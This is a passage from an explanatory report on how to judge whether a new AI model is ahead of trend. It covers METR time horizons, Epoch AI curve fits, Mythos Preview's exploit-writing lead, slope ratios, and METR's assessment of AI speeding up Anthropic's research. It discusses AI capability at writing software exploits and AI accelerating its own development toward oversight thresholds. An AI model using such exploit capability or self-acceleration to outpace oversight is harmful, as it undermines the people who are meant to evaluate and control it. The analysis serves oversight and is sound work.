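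The slope is fairly insensitive to how METR measured its tasks. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though the horizons changed much more. The reanalysis could not test whether METR hired stronger people to time the harder tasks. If it did, the doubling time could change.

METR had also added no models to the data file since May 2026, so the 129-day figure provides little direct evidence about the second half of the year. However, Newsroom America reports that METR's November update still found exponential growth in some abilities.

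### Whether the line is straight

All of this assumes that progress on the chosen scale follows a straight line. If progress has sped up, a line fitted to older data is too low today and makes ordinary models look surprising. Suppose models have improved by 15 points a year lately, but a line fitted to several years of data rises only 10 points a year and last matched the frontier a year ago. A model that keeps up the recent pace is 5 points above the line, and the analyst will report it as 6 months ahead.

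In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most thorough public test of whether this has happened. It used four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. To each it fitted eight curves. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Others included a line with one bend, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a quadratic, an exponential, and a hyperbola that shoots up to infinity on a finite date. (Reasoning models are ones that developers have trained to work through a problem at length before answering.)

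A curve with more parameters will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data it had not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured the curve's errors on later models, then added one more result and repeated. Before running the comparison, Epoch AI chose errors over the next six months as its main measure.

| Measure | First fits used data up to | What predicted best |
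|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Separate lines |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Separate lines |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | One straight line |

On the first three measures, the line for reasoning models started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The result held whether Epoch AI used record-setters, named releases, or either of two daily series. One of the daily series corrects for more frequent releases, which can look like faster progress.

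Epoch AI also tested whether its choice of best-fitting curve depended on a few data points. It removed single results, or blocks of a tenth of the data in the daily series, and checked whether a different curve then fit best. On each measure, several other accelerating curves fit about as well as the pair of lines. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore strong, but the exact rate and the shape of the curve that an official should extend remain uncertain.

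WeirdML may differ because it gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. But there was only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real change in pace. The other three measures are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) works well. An official judging a gain in, say, persuasion or biological planning shouldn't assume the faster rate applies.

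Testing on later data can't remove the hindsight in Epoch AI's choice of candidate trends. The people who included separate lines for reasoning models knew in 2026 that those models had turned out to matter. Nobody fitting curves in early 2024 would have thought to include them. Ho and colleagues show that a forecaster without that knowledge, drawing a straight line through the frontier in September 2024, would have predicted slightly too little progress over the following year. Every model that raised the frontier after October was a reasoning model.

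### The case for a flattening curve

Progress could also be slowing. In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In their fit, the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was June 6, 2025.

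The curve fitted past results closely, with an average squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison overstates the curve's advantage because the two were fitted to different quantities. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the few recent models with long horizons dominate the result. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves only on the data they had fitted. METR objects to logistic fits more generally, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential and tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

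Later results are a better test of the simple S-curve, and they contradict it. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing near that value must level off below about 4.6 hours. METR's newer tasks give somewhat longer horizons, which would raise the ceiling to around 6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Metavert puts the early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17. Even the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is well above both ceilings.

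Ge and colleagues also had a more careful version, which treats a model's ability as the product of two parts, the base model and its reasoning, each with its own S-curve. In this version, the base model's curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so continued growth in the spring could not refute it.

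Its ceiling can be estimated roughly. METR's old seven-month trend, extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2.9 hours, gives a time horizon of about 6 hours in July. Reasoning is then halfway up its curve, so the horizon can only about double, to 12 hours on the old tasks or perhaps 17 on the new ones. Faisal reported that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is more than twice the ceiling, so this version also looks wrong, at least as fitted.

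The idea behind it has held up better. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves spaced out in time grows roughly exponentially until the last curve flattens. A long exponential trend could therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, in which case it would end when the breakthroughs stopped. The researchers said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that they considered continued exponential growth plausible.

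Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the choice of curve matters. It came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 4.9 hours. The table projects that horizon forward at each growth rate.

| Baseline | Expected horizon | Opus 4.6 at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 6.4 hours | 6 months ahead |
| Doubling every 129 days | 7.4 hours | 3 months ahead |
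| Simple S-curve | At most about 6 hours | Above the ceiling, so no number of months |

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, below the expected horizon on either growth rate, so a careful official could have reported that the model was probably, but not certainly, ahead of trend. The older trend implied a record of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but a model was more than halfway there in February.

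### Mythos Preview and the cyber index

The most useful worked example so far concerns hacking. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as a leap in finding software weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a modified form of the ECI method, and compared the new models with the linear trend that earlier models had followed since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

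Much of the disagreement arose because people were talking about different versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. On April 7, Anthropic gave a much stronger version to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, and the 7-month lead refers to that version. An official who relied on tests of the early checkpoint would have put the lead at around 3 months. METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview also comes from an early version, so it may understate the ability of the model that the partners received.

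Saturation caused the rest of the confusion. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym, two of the tests people first used to compare the models, and GPT-5.5 was not far behind. The gap became clear only on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. This is a problem for anyone who has to decide quickly, because the 7-month estimate appeared nine weeks after the partners got the model and depended partly on tests that had come out in the meantime.

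Epoch AI had to make several judgement calls to build the index. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities, but its designers thought that only 60% to 70% of them could lead to the required result, so Epoch AI treated 65% as full marks. Any figure from 50% upwards gave similar results. Epoch AI read some scores off published charts and took others from developers' own reports. It left out the UK AI Security Institute's test of attacks on a simulated network called Cooling Tower, because the institute had not published the average progress that the index needs. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and every other model failed all 10, so the omission may make the index slightly understate Mythos Preview's lead.

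The index mostly covers writing exploits. It says much less about finding vulnerabilities, which earlier models could already do well.

The 90% interval of 3 to 13 months makes it very likely that Mythos Preview was above the trend line, but it isn't a prediction interval, so it doesn't give the chance that a model would land that far above the line. GPT-5.5's interval also excludes zero, and few people would call a 3-month lead extraordinary. The two intervals overlap, so the leads in months alone don't prove that Mythos Preview was better at hacking, although its results on the newer exploit tests are strong evidence that it was.

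Even so, 7 months is a large lead, and this is the clearest example of a trend baseline settling a public argument. The comparison supported Anthropic's claim about exploits and showed why the sceptics had seen something different.

### Limits of a trend line

A trend shows how scores change over time but not what causes the change. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's statistical model estimates horizons without using release dates, and that the exponential appears only when someone plots those estimates against time. Ho and colleagues warn that their forecast leaves out what drives progress, so it cannot predict a slowdown in computing power or a speed-up from AI doing AI research.

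An argument about what causes capability gains can contradict the trend. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing power and had less room to expand. This argument is reasonable, but a line fitted to past scores can't account for it. When a model lands well above the trend, the line also can't show whether the developer found a new method or just spent more money.

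Refitting a trend to include a surprising gain can also make later gains look less surprising. Once the analyst adds the invented model that scored 160 to the data, the line gets steeper, and the expected score three months later rises from about 159 to 161. A next model that scored 161 would then be exactly on trend, although it would have been nearly 2 months ahead of the old line. If progress keeps speeding up, a government that refits after every release may never see anything unexpected. METR's 129-day doubling time already includes Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which is one reason Opus 4.6 looks less surprising against it. Analysts can address this by keeping the old line unchanged and reporting a new model's lead over both the old and refitted lines.

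Finally, the relevance of a trend in test scores depends on the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on OpenAI's and Google's internal work with what benchmark trends would suggest for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the trend-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap may come from Naam's method, which converts ECI scores into time horizons at lengths where nobody has checked the conversion. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 21 months of progress at METR's current pace, which is too much for the conversion alone to explain. A model can be 7 months ahead of trend on benchmarks and still be far from doing the same work reliably in a real organisation.

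## Telling a one-off jump from a faster pace of progress

Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend on hacking tests, but one model doesn't show whether later ones will also be ahead. If the gain was a one-off, later models will improve at the old rate, and may either return to the old trend line or follow a parallel line a few points higher. If the pace of progress has increased, their lead over the old trend will grow every month.

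On an index that normally rises 15 points a year, a one-off jump of 5 points puts a developer 4 months ahead, and the lead is no larger two years later. A developer that instead doubles its pace to 30 points a year starts with no lead, but is 4 months ahead after 4 months and a year ahead after a year.

A faster pace of progress is a larger surprise than a one-off jump, even though it looks less dramatic at first. A jump makes forecasts wrong by a fixed amount, while a faster pace makes them increasingly wrong, and its cause is probably still present. One possible cause is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, in which case the pace could keep rising.

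### The slope ratio

The usual test for a change of pace is the slope ratio:

slope ratio = rate of improvement after the break / rate of improvement before it

The analyst picks a breakpoint, fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 1 means the pace hasn't changed, and a ratio of 2 means progress that used to take a year now takes six months.

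The choice of breakpoint can affect the estimated change in pace more than the data do. The invented model scored 160 when the trend stood at 155. If all the earlier models came out three months apart and sat exactly on the trend line, the slope before the break is 15 points a year wherever the analyst puts the break, but the slope after it varies a lot.

| Later line starts at | Models in the later line | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
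|---|---|---|---|
| The previous model | 2 | 35 | 2.3 |
| Two models back | 3 | 25 | 1.7 |
| Three models back | 4 | 21 | 1.4 |

All three ratios suggest a faster pace, but the only evidence for it is one model that is 5 points above the line. A high last point always tilts a short line upwards. The ratios also depend on when the model was released. If the company had released it a month later, the ratio of 2.3 would have been 1.75.

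An analyst who reports only the most striking breakpoint can make almost any good model look like evidence of an acceleration. As with the fitting window, the analyst should choose the breakpoint in advance or report the ratio for every reasonable choice.

### Anthropic's measurement of Mythos Preview

Anthropic reported several breakpoints. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety and capability document released with the model in April, was the company's first to include a slope ratio. The ratio comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few tests and models link the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

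To measure the pace, Anthropic took the best configuration of each of its models and kept only the models that set a new record. It then fitted a line with a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on two models released two months apart.

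Mythos Preview's own score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic calculated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These error bars measure how much the score depends on the mix of benchmarks Anthropic already tracks, but not how it would change with benchmarks outside that set. Anthropic named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

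The most useful part of the method is what Anthropic calls a walk-forward analysis. The newest model might always look like a break in the trend, for example because developers pay most attention to the tests on which it has just improved. So for each earlier release, Anthropic refitted the whole index using only the data available on that date and checked whether that model would have looked like a break at the time. If most of them had, the result for Mythos Preview would mean little. Anthropic did not publish the ratios from this check, which would show how often the method gives a false alarm. It did conclude that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method used.

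### Anthropic's argument about the cause

The slope ratio matters to Anthropic because its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A doubling from hiring or more computing power doesn't count. Anthropic therefore uses the slope as a screening test. If progress has not sped up, AI has probably not sped it up, though that inference could fail if something else was slowing progress at the same time. Mythos Preview did not pass this test, so the company had to explain the bend and gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace.

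The most direct evidence was that Anthropic had traced the gains to particular advances in human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. This would settle the question if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic wrote that this was also the evidence it was least able to share, though it gave external reviewers some additional detail.

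Anthropic also pointed out that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from older models, so the bend is no evidence about what Mythos Preview itself can do for research. That is a fair point about whether one model crosses a company threshold, but it would not reassure another government. If the older models had already sped up research, a stronger model would presumably speed it up more.

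Another argument was about productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic replied that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Suppose that progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output:

speed-up in progress = (productivity uplift)ᵉ

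If a 40-fold uplift is needed to double the pace, the exponent e is about 0.19, and a 4-fold uplift speeds progress up by only 1.3 times. But ryan_greenblatt estimated that a 4-fold uplift would speed progress up by about 1.75 times. That implies an e of 0.4, in which case an uplift of less than 6 would double the pace. The whole argument therefore depends on e, which is very hard to measure. The 4-fold figure is also weak. METR (2026), in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

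Anthropic said that when it investigated early claims of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, they turned out to be less significant than first reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that this check was biased because it had followed up only the positive claims.

The company concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It gave the most weight to everyday use, in which Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding.

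An official who only wants to know whether the gain was unexpected doesn't need to know why progress sped up, because a breakthrough by human researchers can surprise other states just as much.

### Back on the line with Opus 4.7

Anthropic announced its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 that rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly 5 months ahead of it, while Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead.

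This is weaker evidence for a one-off jump than it seems. Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models above Opus, so Opus 4.7 mainly shows that progress within the older tier was still following its earlier trend. Mythos Preview also had little time to affect Opus 4.7, because Anthropic's staff had been able to use an early version widely only since February 24, about seven weeks before Opus 4.7 was announced.

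Opus 4.7 also exposed a flaw in the slope ratio. Anthropic's method ignores models that don't set a record, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. The ratio therefore stayed at 1.86 to 4.3 even though the newest model was back on the old line. At 13.6 points a year, the old line would take about 5 months to reach Mythos Preview's score. During that time, a company could release several ordinary models without lowering its slope ratio. An analyst should list the models that set no record alongside the ratio.

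### METR's assessment in November

Much more evidence came on November 5, 2026, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff had worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

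METR estimated that AECI scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it said it would not be surprised if the true ratio were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 supports a faster pace, but only under METR's preferred analysis. The range across the alternative analyses extends nearly to 1, which would mean almost no change in pace. An official should quote both ranges.

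In April, Anthropic broke the line at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and got a ratio of 1.86 and a later slope of 28.8 points a year. METR's central estimate, with seven more months of data, was almost the same. The ratio of 4.3 did not last. This is only one case, but it fits the invented example, in which the shortest segments gave the most exaggerated ratios.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-off jump, with the same pace of progress before and after. Data from unreleased models made that argument very hard to defend, and adding it raised the estimate from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's recent system cards to 1.9. A foreign government with only public scores would not have had this evidence.

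METR was much less certain about the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. With a ratio of 1.9, that would mean AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic's claim in April that people had made the key advances could therefore be right about the start of the acceleration, even if AI was causing most of it by the autumn.

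A speed-up of 1.7 is a little short of the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but a doubling is well within the uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, according to a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. The acceleration also surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

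Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR saw the full evidence and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the published version has no figures for separate stages of training, so readers can't tell at which stages AI is supposed to have helped.

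The 1.9 is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster. The 80% is the opinion of capable people who saw data nobody else can see. A government could reasonably act on that opinion, but shouldn't present it to another government as a measurement.

### A late arrival of reasoning models

The best objection to the AI explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread in which nostalgebraist compared Anthropic with OpenAI after METR's assessment. Reasoning models sped up progress at the public frontier in 2024, mostly because of OpenAI, whose models made up much of the frontier at the time. Anthropic's models show no such speed-up in 2024. Their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, on both the ordinary ECI and Anthropic's version.

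Each company has thus had one doubling, at different times. Hardly anyone credited the first to coding agents, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. So nostalgebraist asks why the second shouldn't also be due to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which caused the first and reached its full effect later at Anthropic.

The ratio fell from 1.9 for Anthropic's models to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The timing of the baseline may also explain the difference. METR's earlier period began in March 2024, and Epoch AI dates the acceleration of the public index to April 2024. Nearly all of the earlier period therefore came after the industry's speed-up but before Anthropic's, which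 would make the ratio higher for Anthropic than for the industry.

The industry's ratio could be above 1 even if Anthropic was only catching up, because a combined trend can get steeper when no company in it has recently sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about 10-fold a year, became a bigger share of the total, while OpenAI grew 3- to 4-fold. The capability frontier can change in a similar way. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company's break, and is again now that both have had one. When Anthropic took the lead, the industry's trend began to follow Anthropic's steeper one.

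This objection seriously challenges the 80% figure but not the 1.9, because it accepts that Anthropic sped up. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which is some evidence against nostalgebraist's view. The strength of that evidence depends on what was in the redacted material.

### A jump followed by a moderate speed-up

The chart comparison by dprkay supports a different reading, in which the new Mythos tier brought a substantial jump and moderately faster progress after it. A line with a jump and then 1.63 times the earlier slope fit the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no change of pace, but that argument doesn't apply to dprkay's version, which includes both a jump and a faster pace.

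The internal models may also provide less independent evidence than it appears. Two of them share dates with public models, and dprkay suspects that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The models in each pair are only 1.6 or 1.7 points apart, about three weeks of progress at the current 29 points a year. If dprkay is right, each pair should count as little more than one result.

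The table shows how far Anthropic would be above its old trend line under three interpretations, assuming the old trend line rises 15.5 points a year.

| Reading | April 2026 | October 2026 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in April, then the old pace | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| One jump in April, then 1.63 times the old pace | 6 points | 11 points | 20 points |
| No jump, 1.9 times the old pace since October 2025 | 7 points | 14 points | 28 points |

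In April the three readings were almost indistinguishable, so the scores alone couldn't show which was right. By October the pure-jump reading was well below the other two, but the two faster-pace readings were only 3 points apart, which is about the usual uncertainty in a frontier model's score. If each continues at its own pace, they will be about 8 points apart by October 2027.

### Later data that would tell the explanations apart

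An analyst can check whether a jump was a one-off by starting the later line at the model that jumped, so that the jump itself doesn't affect the slope. In the invented example, a developer that returns to its old pace will have a ratio of 1, and one that has doubled its pace will have a ratio of 2. If the first high score was partly luck, this method will somewhat understate the new pace.

Telling a faster pace from a one-off jump takes a fairly long time. Suppose that a new record-setter appears every three months and that models scatter around the trend line by 2.5 points. If the pace doubled, it would differ from the old pace by about two standard errors after six months and about three after nine. If it rose by only 40%, reaching two standard errors would take about 15 months. An official who has to report within days of a release can say how far the model is above the trend line, but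 can't yet say that progress has sped up.

Comparing models within a tier would help settle dprkay's question. A jump caused by moving to a larger tier happens once, so the slope from one Mythos model to the next should not include it. A slope near 29 points a year would mean the jump explains little, while one near 25, which is 1.63 times the old rate, would favor dprkay's reading. These rates are so close that telling them apart would require several more models.

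It will be harder to use scores to tell nostalgebraist's explanation from METR's, because both fit a steady pace of about twice the old rate. If the speed-up came from reasoning training, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is instead doing a growing share of the research, the slope should keep rising as the models improve. The late slope was 28.8 in April and about 29 in November, so there is no sign yet of a further rise, which slightly favours nostalgebraist's explanation. But the uncertainty is wide enough to hide a rise, and Anthropic probably recalibrated its index between those dates.

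Another test is whether OpenAI's trend clearly breaks again. Reasoning models already sped it up once, so a second break would be hard to attribute to them. Evidence from inside the companies could settle the question sooner, especially estimates of how fast their algorithms are improving and how much of that work AI does. METR has already seen such estimates at Anthropic, so a government with the power to demand them would not need to wait for another year of scores.

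## Predicting a model's abilities from its training compute

The trend baselines above depend on release dates, so a model can beat them just because its developer spent more money. A scaling law accounts for that spending. It is a fitted formula that predicts a model's training loss from its size, data and computing power, and a developer can use it before training begins.

Predicting a model's loss from its training compute works fairly well. But an official needs to know what the model will be able to do, and predicting abilities from loss is much less reliable.

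### From computing power to loss

Loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means that this probability was typically about 14%, and a lower loss means better predictions.

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

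L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts the size term by about a fifth.

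Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants E, A, B, α and β by training more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and finding the values that best fit the models' losses.

To use the formula, a developer has to convert the planned computing power into N and D. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and Hoffmann and colleagues trained their model Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, C operations give N = √(C/120). So 5.9 × 10²³ operations are enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which matches Chinchilla.

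This law has two published sets of constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from a chart and refitted the formula.

| Part of the formula | Original constants | Besiroglu and colleagues' constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A/N^α | 406.4/N^0.3392 = 0.085 | 482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.081 |
| B/D^β | 410.7/D^0.2849 = 0.142 | 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.075 |
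| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The gap of 0.05 matters because, with the newer constants, a developer would need ten times as much computing power to lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.92.

The newer constants are probably better, because they fit the reconstructed data more closely and the original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The same fault produced error bars so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original advice on how to divide a budget between parameters and data has proved more reliable than the original constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in various ways and confirmed that advice. But a baseline needs a prediction of the loss itself, which a developer doesn't have to know exactly to divide a budget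 well.

Even a careful fit can leave a wide range of predictions. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting method to four sets of results from earlier research. They then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training budget in the data. The curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Poor optimisation caused some of this spread, but on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. Their algorithm finds the full range of predictions from near-best fits, and forecasters should publish that range rather than a single curve if they want to judge whether a result is surprising.

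The small runs also have to be well tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so poor tuning tends to raise the smallest models' losses most. This can make the curve too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic, which would hide a real gain.

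### From loss to ability

Forecasters can't tell from a predicted loss alone whether a model will have a dangerous ability. To get a baseline for that ability, they usually plot small models' task scores against their losses, fit a curve, and read off the score at the loss predicted for the large model.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, investigated why predictions from training compute often fail on multiple-choice tests. For each question, they measured how closely scores correlated with training compute in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer, but for only about 40% when it was the right answer's probability relative to the other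 choices. The correlation was weaker still for accuracy.

Accuracy is hard to predict from training compute because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The right answer has become twice as likely, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Smoother scoring makes some sudden jumps disappear, but the Brier score, which is smoother than accuracy, was still about as hard to predict as the relative probability it is calculated from.

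Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores were noisy or flat, fell with scale, rose and fell, or jumped suddenly.

The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments and isn't a success rate for forecasts of today's best models. Some of the irregularity also depended on the set-up. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ scores showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Still, the result means a forecaster should have to show a regular curve for the particular task before anyone relies on the forecast.

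The method also assumes that the training data stay the same. Models trained on the same data to the same loss have roughly the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design, but Lourie, Cho and colleagues warn that this no longer holds when the data change. Developers often change their data. A developer that added much more computer code could produce a model that is far better at programming without a lower loss on ordinary text.

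### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example of a developer predicting both loss and ability. To predict loss, OpenAI fitted a simpler formula, L = aCᵇ + c, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here C is training compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run started, without looking at any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss on a set of the company's own code was very close to it.

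For ability, OpenAI predicted results on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, from models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute. The formula was

average of −log(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

where α and k are fitted constants. An invented case shows how a smooth curve can predict a large change in score. Suppose a small model solves a problem 5% of the time, so that −log(pass rate) is 3, and this number falls by a third with each tenfold increase in compute. After a thousandfold increase it is 0.89, which is a pass rate of 41%.

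OpenAI recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The 15 missing problems are a bigger limitation for an official than the error on the easiest group. OpenAI couldn't estimate very low pass rates, so the method covered only problems that every small model solved at least occasionally. A dangerous ability may well be one that small models never show. The report also describes a trend that reversed. Larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find abilities that get worse with scale, but GPT-4 did well.

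GPT-4 is good evidence that a developer can predict a coding score across a thousandfold increase in compute if it keeps the same training method. Outsiders could not have made the prediction, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and compute.

### Predicting one ability from others

Outsiders can use public models in place of their own small runs. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores on standard tests for 77 models from 21 families. Three underlying measures of ability explained about 97% of the variation in those scores, and the most important one explained nearly 80% by itself. In simplified form, their law has two parts:

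ability = θ × log(compute) + ν

task score = σ(β × ability + α)

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve from the capability index. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently a family turns compute into ability, so they differ between families, while β and α describe the task and are the same for every family. This lets a forecaster combine models from different developers.

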